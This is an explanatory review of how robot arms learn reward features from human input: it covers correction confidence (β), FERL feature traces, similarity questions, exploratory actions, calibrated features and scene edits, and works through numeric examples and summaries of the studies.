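When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the most likely β for the whole set to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. When participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights and β was low.

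### Estimating β from a push

Updating a joint belief about β and the weights is too slow during a correction, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the person's actual push, u. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 7, λ = 1 and a push with a squared size of 10. If a push of 9 would have had the same effect on the features, β is 3.5. If a push of 3 would have been enough, β is 0.5, and most of the person's effort went into something that the robot doesn't measure. Pushing an arm straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, for example, while pushing it mostly sideways is not.

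To interpret these values, the researchers asked 12 more people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their bodies or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β with different features removed from the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the list contained the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). From these data the robot can estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push, and it scales the update accordingly:

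θ′ = θ + αp(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

In the full method, p also depends on the new weights, so the computer has to solve for them numerically. When p = 1, the update follows the ordinary rule, and when p = 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. If length is the only feature and p is 0.1, the push towards route B moves the weight from −1 to −0.97 instead of −0.7.

Bobu and colleagues compared estimating β with the ordinary rule in a study with 12 other participants. The robot arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's feature totals significantly closer to those of the desired trajectory (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the added caution did no measurable harm.

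Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table but leaves the cup tilted. To correct the tilt, the person has to teach the robot the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask to be taught the feature when β falls below a threshold.

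### Is it a missing feature or a clumsy push?

A low β does not prove that a feature is missing. A person who knows what she wants may still push a heavy arm in the wrong direction, even if the robot's features can represent her preference. Her push then looks inefficient for every feature, as it would if she cared about a feature the robot lacked. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

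In one such case from their demonstrations, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, defined as the cup's distance from the table added up over the whole path. The best trajectory by this definition drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Individual demonstrations therefore left the robot unsure, although all 12 together led it to the right weights.

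The robot can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that a feature is missing. When participants who were protecting their clothes started from a different position, some of their demonstrations happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This error is more serious than a false alarm because the robot's confidence gives it no reason to ask for help. After a false alarm, the person only spends some time teaching a feature that the robot already has.

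Repeated corrections could help the robot tell whether a low β comes from clumsy pushes or a missing feature. Clumsy pushes should scatter in different directions, while pushes about a missing feature should keep pointing the same way, such as away from the laptop. The shortcut for corrections evaluates each push separately, so it cannot use this pattern. A robot that waited for a second or third unexplained push before asking for a new feature would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would carry the coffee over the laptop a few more times.

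### Learning from corrections without a list of features

Mehta and Losey avoid the problem by using a neural reward model that needs no list of features. They train several such networks on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, in whatever order the person gives them. From all three, the networks learn to score what the person showed or preferred above the alternatives. For physical input, the computer generates these alternatives by slightly deforming the person's trajectory, so a single demonstration yields many training examples. A demonstration outlines the whole task, and a correction refines one part of it. The robot can also ask the person to rank trajectories chosen to reduce its remaining uncertainty.

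In simulations and a user study, this approach learned manipulation tasks more accurately than the existing methods Mehta and Losey compared it with, and participants preferred it. The advantage was greatest for new or unexpected tasks, where a method tied to known features should do worst.

A neural network's flexibility makes a missing feature less of a problem, but it also makes it harder to notice that the robot has misunderstood. As with comparisons, the network can fit a push away from the laptop in many ways, so β will rarely fall. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem with any expressive reward and see no remedy except more, and more varied, human input. A robot with a short list of features has some chance of recognising a push that it cannot explain, but someone then has to supply the missing feature.

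## How can a person teach the missing feature with feature traces?

When a person pushes a robot and none of its features can explain the push, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues published in 2021, has her show the robot only the feature it lacks. The robot then uses her original push to set the feature's weight. If the robot learned a new reward from demonstrations of the whole task instead, she would have to guide the cup across the kitchen many times, and the robot would have to work out what she was avoiding.

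She teaches the feature with *feature traces*, which are sequences of states along which the feature falls steadily from high to low. To teach closeness to the laptop, she takes hold of the robot's arm, places its hand directly above the middle of the laptop and moves it away until it is far enough for her. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. The movements don't have to accomplish any part of the task.

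### What the robot assumes about a trace

A trace is a series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and the robot makes two assumptions about the feature φ along it:

φ(s₀) ≥ φ(s₁) ≥ … ≥ φ(sₙ), with φ(s₀) ≈ 1 and φ(sₙ) ≈ 0

Each trace starts where the feature's value is highest and ends where it is lowest, and the value should never rise along the way. Nobody moves a heavy arm perfectly, so the robot treats the order of states in a trace as noisy evidence, which allows for small wobbles.

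For some features, a trace can't cover the whole range. If the person wants the arm to avoid two objects and, to a lesser extent, the gap between them, a trace that starts in the gap starts at a middling value. She can then rate the start or the end from 0 to 10. If she rates the start 5, training treats that state as halfway up the feature's range instead of equal to the starts of other traces.

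*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of the work, rejects having the person rate every state in this way instead of giving traces, because the robot would need a very large number of ratings and people are unreliable when they put numbers on their preferences. To give a trace, such as moving the arm away from a laptop, the person only needs to know which direction decreases the feature.

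The method works best when the traces cover different parts of the space. The robot learns no more from ten copies of one movement than from a single copy. A person can easily vary the traces for distance from an object, but may find this harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects.

### From traces to a trained feature

The feature is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which takes the raw state and returns a number. To train it, the robot converts the traces into two kinds of examples. Any two states from the same trace form an *ordered pair*, because the earlier state should have the higher value. The starts of any two traces form a *tie*, as do their ends, because every trace should start at the top of the feature's range and end at the bottom.

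A trace of 39 states, the average length in the 2021 experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410, along with 45 ties between starts and 45 between ends. In the journal version, the average is 31 states, which would give 4,650 pairs. The pairs carry far less information than the same number of separate answers would, because they all come from ten arm movements and many involve nearly identical states. Still, making ten movements is much less work than answering the hundreds of comparisons that a reward network needs.

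The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards, gives P(s above s′), the probability that state s has the higher value. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ log P(s above s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs and the second over the ties. Suppose that the network gives 0.9 to a state above the laptop and 0.2 to a later state beside it. The probability of the correct order is 0.67, and the pair adds 0.40 to the loss. With the two values swapped, it would add 1.10. A tie adds least when both values are equal.

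The ordered pairs alone don't connect the traces to one another. One trace could run from 1 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0, each correctly ordered, although both start directly above the laptop. The ties prevent this, but they are few and have a weak effect. Two starts that differ by 1 add only 0.12 more to the loss than two equal starts, whereas reversing an ordered pair that is 1 apart adds 1.00. Bobu and colleagues found that training could settle on features whose starts had clearly different values, so they included each tie five times and multiplied its loss by ten, which gives the 90 ties the influence of 4,500.

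The 2021 paper defines the feature as a number between 0 and 1, so the probability for any pair cannot exceed e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, even when one state is directly above the laptop and the other is far away. This limit can make a sudden drop in the feature fit a trace better than an even slope. For a trace of four states, the evenly spaced values 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 have a total loss of 2.76, while the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a lower loss of 2.64, because a single drop across the whole range separates the early states from the late ones as much as possible.

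In the journal version, the network can return any non-negative number, which removes the limit of 0.73, and the program rescales the finished feature. Values of 6, 4, 2 and 0 have a loss of 0.42, against 1.40 for 6, 6, 0 and 0, so training favors the even slope. Rescaling gives all the features a similar range, so their weights reflect their relative importance. The person has still shown the robot only an order, so how quickly the feature falls between the top and the bottom depends on the loss, the network and how she moved the arm.

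### From the feature to a new route

FERL fits this training into the correction method:

1. The person pushes the arm while it follows its planned path. The robot records how far the arm deviates, 100 times a second, until she lets go.
2. From the start of the push, the robot estimates β, its confidence that its features can explain what she did. If β is high enough, it updates its weights with the ordinary correction rule.
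3. If β falls below a threshold, the robot stops and asks for traces. The researchers set the threshold at 0.1 without tuning it extensively.
4. The robot trains the network on the traces and adds the result to its list of features, with a weight of 0.
5. It returns the arm to where it was before the lesson and applies the correction rule to the push that it could not explain earlier.
6. It plans a new path and carries on.

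The weight starts at 0 because the traces teach the robot what to measure, but not whether the person wants more or less of it. Someone who wants the robot to hover near her laptop, perhaps to film the screen, could give the same traces as someone who wants it to stay away. The robot learns which one she wants only from her push. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which Bobu and colleagues expect to be the new one.

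In the cup example, the robot starts with one feature, length, with a weight of −1. The traces add laptop exposure with a weight of 0, so the robot would still plan route A. The push changes route A into route B, which lowers exposure from 0.8 to 0.1. With a step size of 1, the new exposure weight is 0 + (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.7. Route B then scores −1.3 − 0.07 = −1.37 and route A scores −1.0 − 0.56 = −1.56, so the robot carries the coffee around the laptop.

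This depends on how well the network has learned the feature. Suppose it has learned only roughly where the laptop is, and gives the routes exposures of 0.65 and 0.25. The first push then moves the weight only to −0.4, route A still ranks higher, and the person has to push again.

### Six features on a real arm

To test how accurate such features are, Bobu and colleagues taught six of them to a JACO arm with seven joints. The teacher was an expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked.

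| Feature | What it should measure | How the expert traced it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From the middle of the laptop outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in various places |
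| Personal space | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front as to the side | From right in front of the person outwards, farther in front than to the side |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | From the objects outwards, plus traces with labels for the gap |

The expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 each for the moved laptop and the two objects. The researchers trained networks on random selections of these traces and compared each learned feature with the intended one in 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach. Many of these states were far from any trace, so a network that had only memorised the movements would have done badly. They used the error of an untrained network as a baseline.

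The learned features had much smaller errors than untrained ones (p < 0.0001), and errors generally fell as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. With ten traces, most features closely resembled the intended ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the feature for the two objects.

### Traces against demonstrations

An accurate feature is only useful if it leads to an accurate reward, so Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations. The network starts with a guess at the reward, and a planner finds the best trajectories under that guess, with the same starting points and goals as the demonstrations. Training then raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectories and lowers that of the planned ones, and the cycle repeats 50 times.

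In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered: the laptop, the table or personal space. It had another feature that mattered equally, and the angle of the cup, which had a true weight of zero and tested whether the methods could learn to ignore something irrelevant. Both methods had access to the known features. FERL received up to ten traces plus corrections, and the other method received up to ten demonstrations, which were longer than the traces and averaged 61 states. The researchers chose some demonstrations to focus on the missing feature and others to show how to trade it off against the known feature that mattered.

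FERL's reward was closer to the true one than the demonstration method's, whatever the amount of data (p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while the demonstration method's error showed no such trend and varied more depending on which demonstrations it received. When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals, FERL's paths scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). In the hardest task, ten traces recovered most of the structure of personal space, whereas the demonstrations produced only a broad region of low reward.

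Bobu and colleagues offer several reasons for this advantage. A good demonstration avoids the laptop, so it contains no states above it and the network has to extrapolate the reward there, whereas a trace starts in those states. A demonstration also mixes all of the person's preferences together. If she carries the cup round the laptop, she may care about the laptop, but the movement could also fit a preference for curved paths or for keeping the cup upright. The network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the same movement. Finally, a demonstration provides evidence about the total reward of a trajectory, while a trace orders its individual states.

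The comparison does favour FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, a form that FERL assumes and the demonstration network had to learn. In a further test in the journal version, the researchers replaced the deep network with a weighted sum of up to ten random features, which were untrained networks, and this model did worse than the deep network. The result suggests that the form alone is not enough and that the features must also be relevant, as the traces made them in FERL.

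### Teaching by people who did not design the method

An expert knows what data the network needs. To test whether non-experts could also teach features, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people on campus, 11 of them men, all aged 18 to 30 and with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one by hand.

Participants watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised for ten minutes on a feature for distance from a person. They saw a 3D picture of the feature, gave ten traces and looked at what the robot had learned, while a researcher explained what had gone right and wrong. All declined a second try. They then taught the table, laptop and personal-space features with ten traces each and received no feedback until the end.

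The features taught by the 12 non-expert participants had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from features taught by experts (p = 0.0964), but a study this small can easily miss a real difference, and the researchers expect non-experts to do somewhat worse.

In a questionnaire, participants mostly said they knew which traces to give and that the robot had learned the right feature. The evidence that they found the teaching effortless was weaker, and several blamed the mouse for the difficulty. Participants who did better than average on all three features were also more certain, before seeing any results, that they had succeeded (p = 0.001). People may therefore have some sense of whether their teaching worked, so a robot could ask them.

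The researchers also put the participants' features into rewards for the three tasks above. These rewards were still more accurate than those the demonstration method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). However, an expert gave the corrections that set the weights, because giving them in the simulator would have been very difficult. No participant went through the whole sequence of pushing the arm, receiving a request and teaching the missing feature.

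### Teaching every feature from scratch

So far, the robot has lacked only one feature. Bobu and colleagues also considered a robot that starts with none, for example because its owner wants to design the reward for her home herself. She teaches the features one at a time with traces and then gives a few demonstrations of the task, from which the robot learns the weights. It repeatedly plans its own trajectories and adjusts the weights:

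θ′ = θ + α(average Φ of the demonstrations − average Φ of the robot's trajectories)

This is the correction rule, but it uses demonstrations instead of the corrected path. If the robot's routes have more laptop exposure than the person's, the weight on exposure goes down until the difference disappears.

The researchers tested this with rewards that depended on the table alone, on the table and laptop, or on the table, laptop and personal space. With all three features, FERL received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations (about 1,100 states), while the demonstration method received up to 30 demonstrations (about 1,900 states).

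With features taught by an expert, FERL's rewards were more accurate overall than the demonstration method's (p < 0.0001). But when only the table mattered, the demonstration method also learned a good reward once it had enough data, and its paths were just as good. Path quality did not differ significantly between the methods across all three tasks. FERL's advantage became significant only after the researchers removed the one-feature task from the analysis. This makes sense because a reward with one simple feature involves no trade-offs, but a test chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence.

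With the features that the 12 participants had taught, FERL had no reliable advantage. A single noisy feature had still helped a robot that already knew the others, but this reward was built entirely from noisy features. The researchers suggest treating the result with caution, because the participants had to judge three-dimensional distances on a flat screen, while the other method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. They hope that guiding a real arm would give better results but have not tested this.

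It would therefore help if the robot could tell when it has learned a feature badly. Bobu and colleagues suggest two checks. The robot could add the new feature to its list, estimate β again, and keep the feature only if the list now explains the push. It could also show the person a picture of the feature, or the behaviour that results from it, and let her decide. Neither check is part of FERL, which can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes this limit to one type of edit as a general weakness of earlier methods.

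### When the network learns the wrong thing

A person who drags the robot's hand away from the laptop usually changes the hand's orientation too. If the hand tilts steadily more as it moves away, the network can fit the traces by learning tilt instead of distance. Its output will then be wrong whenever the hand is tilted above the laptop or level beside it.

Because of this problem, Bobu and colleagues limited the inputs to their networks. The arm's seven joint angles and the positions of two objects were enough to describe the state, but the network learned better when it also received each joint's calculated position and orientation. This brought the state to 97 numbers, and the network often relied on coincidences among them. The researchers reduced the state to the 27 position coordinates and nine numbers for the hand's orientation. That was still too many for some features, especially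 personal space and the moved laptop, so in the main experiments each network received either the positions or the orientation, not both.

Someone has to make that choice for every new feature. The robot can try to make it automatically by using half of the traces to train one network on each group of numbers, then checking which network better predicts the order in the other half. This picked the right group in about 85% of experiments, but when it picked the wrong one, the learned feature was worse than one trained without any selection. The robot could also ask the person whether the feature concerns where the hand is or how it is turned, and her answer would probably be more reliable.

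Choosing the right group is sometimes not enough. The network learned only a blurred version of the feature for the two objects, even though it used only the 27 positions. It learned the finer detail when the researchers gave it only the nine numbers that mattered, which were the positions of the hand and the two objects.

Objects that stand close together cause a similar difficulty. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested FERL and three newer models on a laptop feature. All four learned it from traces of the robot's movements when the laptop stood alone. When a cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood next to the laptop, none of them tied the feature to the laptop. They learned high values around the place where the two objects had been standing. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup and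 from that part of the table, so the traces fit all three explanations. The test was small, with traces that the researchers made themselves and five training runs per setting, but the ambiguity comes from the traces rather than from a particular network. Comparisons are ambiguous in the same way when the laptop's owner sits right in front of it.

A person can avoid part of this problem by moving the laptop between traces, as the expert did for the moved-laptop feature. That feature needed more traces, and a user would have to realise that the robot might confuse the laptop with its place on the table.

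The network also cannot learn anything that is missing from the state. In another test by Ngui and colleagues, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it carried an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its state contains objects' positions but not their properties. Bobu and colleagues' experiments also assumed that these positions were known. A robot in a home would have to get them from a camera. Learning directly from the images would replace 27 numbers with many thousands, and the network could find far more coincidences among them. The researchers suggest compressing the images first or using methods that identify causes instead of correlations, but they tested neither.

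### Preferences that are hard to trace

Some preferences don't suit feature traces. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example, since a person may want it without knowing where to start the arm or which way to move it. They also expect constraints to be cumbersome to teach. If the arm must never cross the edge of a table, all positions beyond the edge are equally bad and all positions before it are equally good. A trace across the edge would teach the robot to rank positions on the same side, which should all have the same value.

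A trace also has to start where the feature is at its worst. For the coffee feature, the expert started with the cup upside down, which a person would not want to do with hot coffee in it. The traces for personal space started with the arm right in front of someone. Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality because a virtual arm can be in a bad position without damaging anything.

The user study also did not test whether people can work out for themselves which feature to teach, because the researchers told participants which one to teach and showed them a picture of the one they practised on. Someone who has just pushed a robot arm away from her laptop presumably knows why, and Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption. But she may have reacted to the laptop, the papers next to it or the speed of the arm, and her traces will only be useful if she has identified the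 right one.

The robot cannot help her much with this, because a low β indicates that something is missing but not what. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. It identifies these features because their values vary widely between demonstrations, while people keep the features they care about more constant. But the robot can detect this variation only in features it can already measure. A robot without a feature for laptops can only ask the person to show it what she meant.

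## Which other kinds of human input can teach features?

To teach a feature with traces, a person has to know which feature the robot lacks, start where that feature is at its worst, and avoid changing anything else that matters while moving the arm. Other kinds of input relax some of these demands. People can say which behaviours look alike, try out behaviours that interest them, judge how a stove's heat changes the importance of keeping away from it, or move an object instead of the robot.

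All of these teach the robot what to pay attention to before, or separately from, teaching it what the person wants. A robot's *representation* is the set of numbers it uses to describe a situation. It could be a list of features, such as path length and laptop exposure, or the output of a neural network that compresses each trajectory into a few numbers. In *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), Bobu and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assume a robot's representation will match a person's. Raw sensor readings should contain everything the person cares about, but learning a reward from them would take too much human data. *What Matters to You?* (2023) describes the same problem for robots that see through cameras, which need both a representation of the images and a reward before they can optimise their behaviour.

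This leads to the stronger claim that people should teach the representation first, through input designed for that purpose. The usual approach is to train on comparisons or demonstrations and hope that a good representation forms along the way.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into features they could teach one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. In the cup example, route A could pass over the laptop, route B could go round it on the left, and a new route C could go round it on the right. Route B may lie closer to A than to C, but someone thinking about the laptop will say that B and C are alike. She doesn't have to name the laptop or say whether she wants the cup near it.

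The robot uses her answers to train a network that places every trajectory at a point in a *feature space*, with similar trajectories close together. For this answer, the loss is

loss = max(d(B, C) − d(B, A) + α, 0) + max(d(C, B) − d(C, A) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two points and α is a margin. Suppose that the space has one dimension, α is 1, and the untrained network puts A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3. The first term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second is 0, because C is already much farther from A than from B. If training moves B to 2.5, both terms fall to 0.

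This loss doesn't involve a reward. After training the network, the researchers freeze it and feed its output into a second network, which learns one person's reward from ordinary comparisons. For the next person, they retrain only the second network from scratch.

The researchers first tested this on simulated people whose true features they knew. In the harder of two tests, a robot arm moved around a laptop and a person. Each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, and four features mattered: height above the table, the cup's angle, and closeness to the laptop and to the person. Other networks learned a representation from the same number of ordinary comparisons, made by either one simulated person or 10 or 50 with different preferences. They then used each representation to learn 20 new rewards.

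With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted the four features better than the other methods and led to more accurate rewards. With 100 answers, it did no better than the others, although 100 were enough in a simpler grid world. The comparison-trained networks did surprisingly badly, often worse than a network with random parameters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned properties that happened to correlate with the training preferences, and that it is harder to learn from a wrong bias than from no bias. Collecting the comparisons from more people doesn't necessarily help, because 100 comparisons from 50 people is only two per person.

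The researchers then recruited ten people, most of them with a technical background, for a study with two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, and one network learned from all 1,000 answers. Each participant then received a scenario that implied a preference and answered 100 comparisons accordingly. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen meant that the arm should stay high above the table. The trained network's output was twice as predictive of the two features as a random network's output (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on the trained network also predicted participants' remaining comparisons better (p = 0.025).

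The researchers trained the feature space on nine people's answers and tested it on the tenth person's preferences, to see whether it would work for someone who had not helped to teach it. It again did better than the random network (p = 0.043), and almost as well as when it was trained on all ten people's answers. A manufacturer could therefore plausibly collect similarity answers from many people so that new owners would not have to give their own.

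The benefit was much smaller with real people than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on their view of the arm. Others struggled when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which feature counted more. That decision is partly a preference, so their answers may have been less neutral than the method assumes. The researchers had also told participants which two features to consider, so the study doesn't show whether similarity questions can uncover features that nobody has mentioned.

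Similarity questions spare people the physical work of giving traces, such as holding a cup upside down, but they don't remove the problem of features that change together.

### Learning from what people try out

Answering 100 questions about similarity is still tedious, and it doesn't visibly improve the robot. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA) (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) learns features from how people look through the options and try some of them, which they already do when they customise a robot.

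Twenty-five participants designed four signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped people find things in a room. The signals showed, for example, that Kuri was searching or had found the item. For each signal, participants chose a video for the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement from a database of several thousand options. The interface listed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could play any of them on the robot. CLEA treats the options they played as "explored" and the rest as "ignored".

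Training uses the same loss as SIRL, but without asking anyone which behaviours are alike. The program takes two behaviours at random from one group and one from the other, and treats the two from the same group as the similar pair. This assumption is crude, because a participant may try a bark and a chime for entirely different reasons, or ignore a sound because she never scrolled down to it. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many people and choices, and the data are quick to collect. Participants made about 73 exploratory choices each, averaging nine seconds per choice, whereas picking a favourite from a set of three took 27 seconds.

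To test the features on new people, the researchers had 42 others rank behaviours, in ten rounds of five. They compared three versions of CLEA with random networks, large pre-trained models and autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress a behaviour and reconstruct it without human input. They used four criteria for a good representation from Bobu and colleagues' account of alignment:

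- *Completeness* means that the representation contains what is needed to predict a person's choices. A combination of CLEA and an autoencoder did best for videos and sounds, but for head movements it only tied with CLEA alone and a random network.
- *Simplicity* means that a weighted sum of the features is enough. For each kind of signal, the researchers tried spaces with 8 to 128 dimensions. Some version of CLEA recovered people's preferences best in 13 of the 15 cases.
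- *Minimality* means that few numbers are enough. With only eight, a version of CLEA did best for all three kinds of signal.
- *Explainability* means that a person can make sense of the representation. The researchers measured how close people's favourite behaviours were to examples from the first study, which a robot could show as an explanation. A version of CLEA again did best, but nobody checked whether people would understand these explanations.

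Winning 13 of 15 cases makes the results for simplicity look better than they are. CLEA without an autoencoder won only one case, so most of the wins came from combining human data with an autoencoder, which needs none. The best score was only 0.44, on a scale where 1 means that the robot had the right weights from the start, so the features helped but left much of people's taste unexplained.

CLEA removes the separate teaching session that traces require, but it needs a large collection of behaviours that are all safe to try. That is easy to arrange for sounds but harder for an arm carrying coffee. Dennler and colleagues also point out that people who already know their robot may stop exploring, in which case the robot would stop receiving this data.

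### Searching a learned feature space

Once the robot has a feature space, it still has to find the behaviour that a particular person likes. The questions with the highest information gain compare behaviours that the robot's current estimate rates as equal, so that her answer will break the tie. As the estimate improves, these behaviours also score close to zero on her true preferences, and the questions become frustrating because she sees little sign that the robot is learning.

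*Improving through Interaction* combines information gain with CMA-ES, a search method that samples candidate behaviours from a distribution over the feature space. The person ranks some of the candidates, and the algorithm moves the distribution towards the ones she prefers and stretches it in promising directions. Plain CMA-ES tends to propose candidates that look similar, so the new version, CMA-ES-IG, samples many candidates, groups them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster.

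In simulations with four features, pure information gain estimated preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG, with an average alignment of 0.93 compared with 0.88. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 compared with 0.37. It also took about 5 milliseconds to produce a question, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. These advantages matter because learned spaces often have many dimensions.

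Fourteen people then used the methods to teach a robot arm to hand them objects and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions, ranking three behaviours at a time. They found CMA-ES-IG more responsive to their input than either of the other methods and easier to use than plain CMA-ES, and they preferred it overall. The study relied on participants' ratings because the researchers could not observe their true preferences directly.

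The feature spaces in this study came from autoencoders, not from CLEA or similarity questions. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct a movement, which may not be what a person notices. Dennler and colleagues note that gestures for fear and excitement can have very similar joint positions but completely different meanings. A search can't find differences that its feature space doesn't represent, so it would make sense to try CMA-ES-IG on features that people have helped shape.

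### When context changes how much a feature matters

A feature trace can teach a robot what counts as close to the stove, but not that closeness matters more when the stove is hot. Calibrated features solve this by letting the context change the feature while its weight stays the same. This assumes that the person always puts safety above speed, and that the heat only changes how unsafe a given distance is.

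To teach a calibrated feature, a person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, given the context. For example, the robot might be equally close to the stove in both states, but the stove is hot in only one. The person judges only that feature, not how much she cares about the stove compared with the length of the route. As with traces, the network that computes the feature learns from her answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values.

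Suppose passing the stove scores 1.0 when it is cold and 0.2 when it is hot. The formula then gives the cold state a probability of 0.69. A detour raises the hot score to 0.9 and leaves the cold score at 1.0. If the feature has a weight of 1 and the detour's extra length reduces the reward by 0.3, the detour changes the total reward by +0.4 when the stove is hot and −0.3 when it is cold. The robot therefore takes the detour only when the stove is hot, without any change in its weights.

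The method's developers tested calibrated features on simulated arms that carried blocks of different weights, cups with different amounts of liquid, and utensils of varying sharpness. They compared these features with networks that learned a shared representation from comparisons for up to 50 different rewards. Every method received the same number of answers at this stage, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. Each method then learned new rewards from ordinary comparisons. With five comparisons, calibrated features ranked 75% to 86% of new pairs correctly, while the best alternative ranked 65% to 75%. Calibrated features needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

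This tenfold saving doesn't include the first stage. If one method needs five comparisons per reward and another needs 50, and both start with 300 answers about features, the totals for a single reward are 305 and 350. For ten rewards they are 350 and 800. The method therefore helps mainly when a robot has to learn many preferences that depend on the same features. It also had an advantage in these tests because the true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form it assumes.

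Twelve people then taught the robot how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove, and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. They answered 100 questions about each, and rated the resulting features without knowing how many answers had been used to train them. On a scale from 4 to 28, the original features scored 12.3 on average. Features trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers scored 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so most of the benefit came from the first 50. However, participants judged pictures of the features and did not see a robot act on them.

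The 12 people differed in how they wanted the robot to behave around a hot stove. Seven wanted it to keep farther away as the heat increased. The other five each had their own rule. One wanted it to stay a fixed distance from the stove whatever the temperature, and another made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula. A feature that a manufacturer taught from other people's answers would suit many owners but not all.

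The method can calibrate a basic feature, such as distance from the stove, only if it already has that feature. Traces can supply it, so the two methods complement each other. In the simulations with continuous contexts, the networks also sometimes failed to learn that a feature stops mattering altogether, for example when the cup is empty. The developers suggest that traces might help here by providing dense data within a single important context.

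### Moving the object instead of the robot

When a cup stands next to a laptop, a trace can't show which of them the person cares about. Ngui and colleagues let the person edit the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person slides the laptop away from the robot arm's path, until they find the movement acceptable. Since the arm's path, speed, posture and distance from the cup stay the same, the laptop's new position is the natural explanation for the improvement.

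The series of scenes forms a trace from high to low, which can train a feature just as a series of arm positions can, but the network needs information about the objects as well as the arm. The researchers' relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and properties such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Sliding the laptop ten centimetres to the left then changes its relative position in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace.

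A small network gives each object o a score g(o), and the model combines the scores with a soft maximum:

combined score = T log Σ exp(g(o) / T)

With T = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a laptop scoring 2 and a cup scoring 0 give a combined score of 2.01. The highest-scoring object therefore determines the feature almost by itself, and adding harmless objects to the table changes it little.

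The relational model learned from scene edits that the laptop mattered rather than the cup, but FERL did not. Two graph networks, which learn the relations between objects instead of being given them, learned to avoid too wide an area, possibly because they can use the position of any object in the scene. Moving the laptop also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table. The relational model ignores these distances because it only compares objects with the hand, but a graph network can wrongly learn that they matter.

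The graph networks did better when the preference depended on what the robot was carrying. The researchers gave them arm traces with an open cup, where the laptop mattered, and "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The networks learned almost perfectly that the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is closed. In extended reality, a person could give such examples by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

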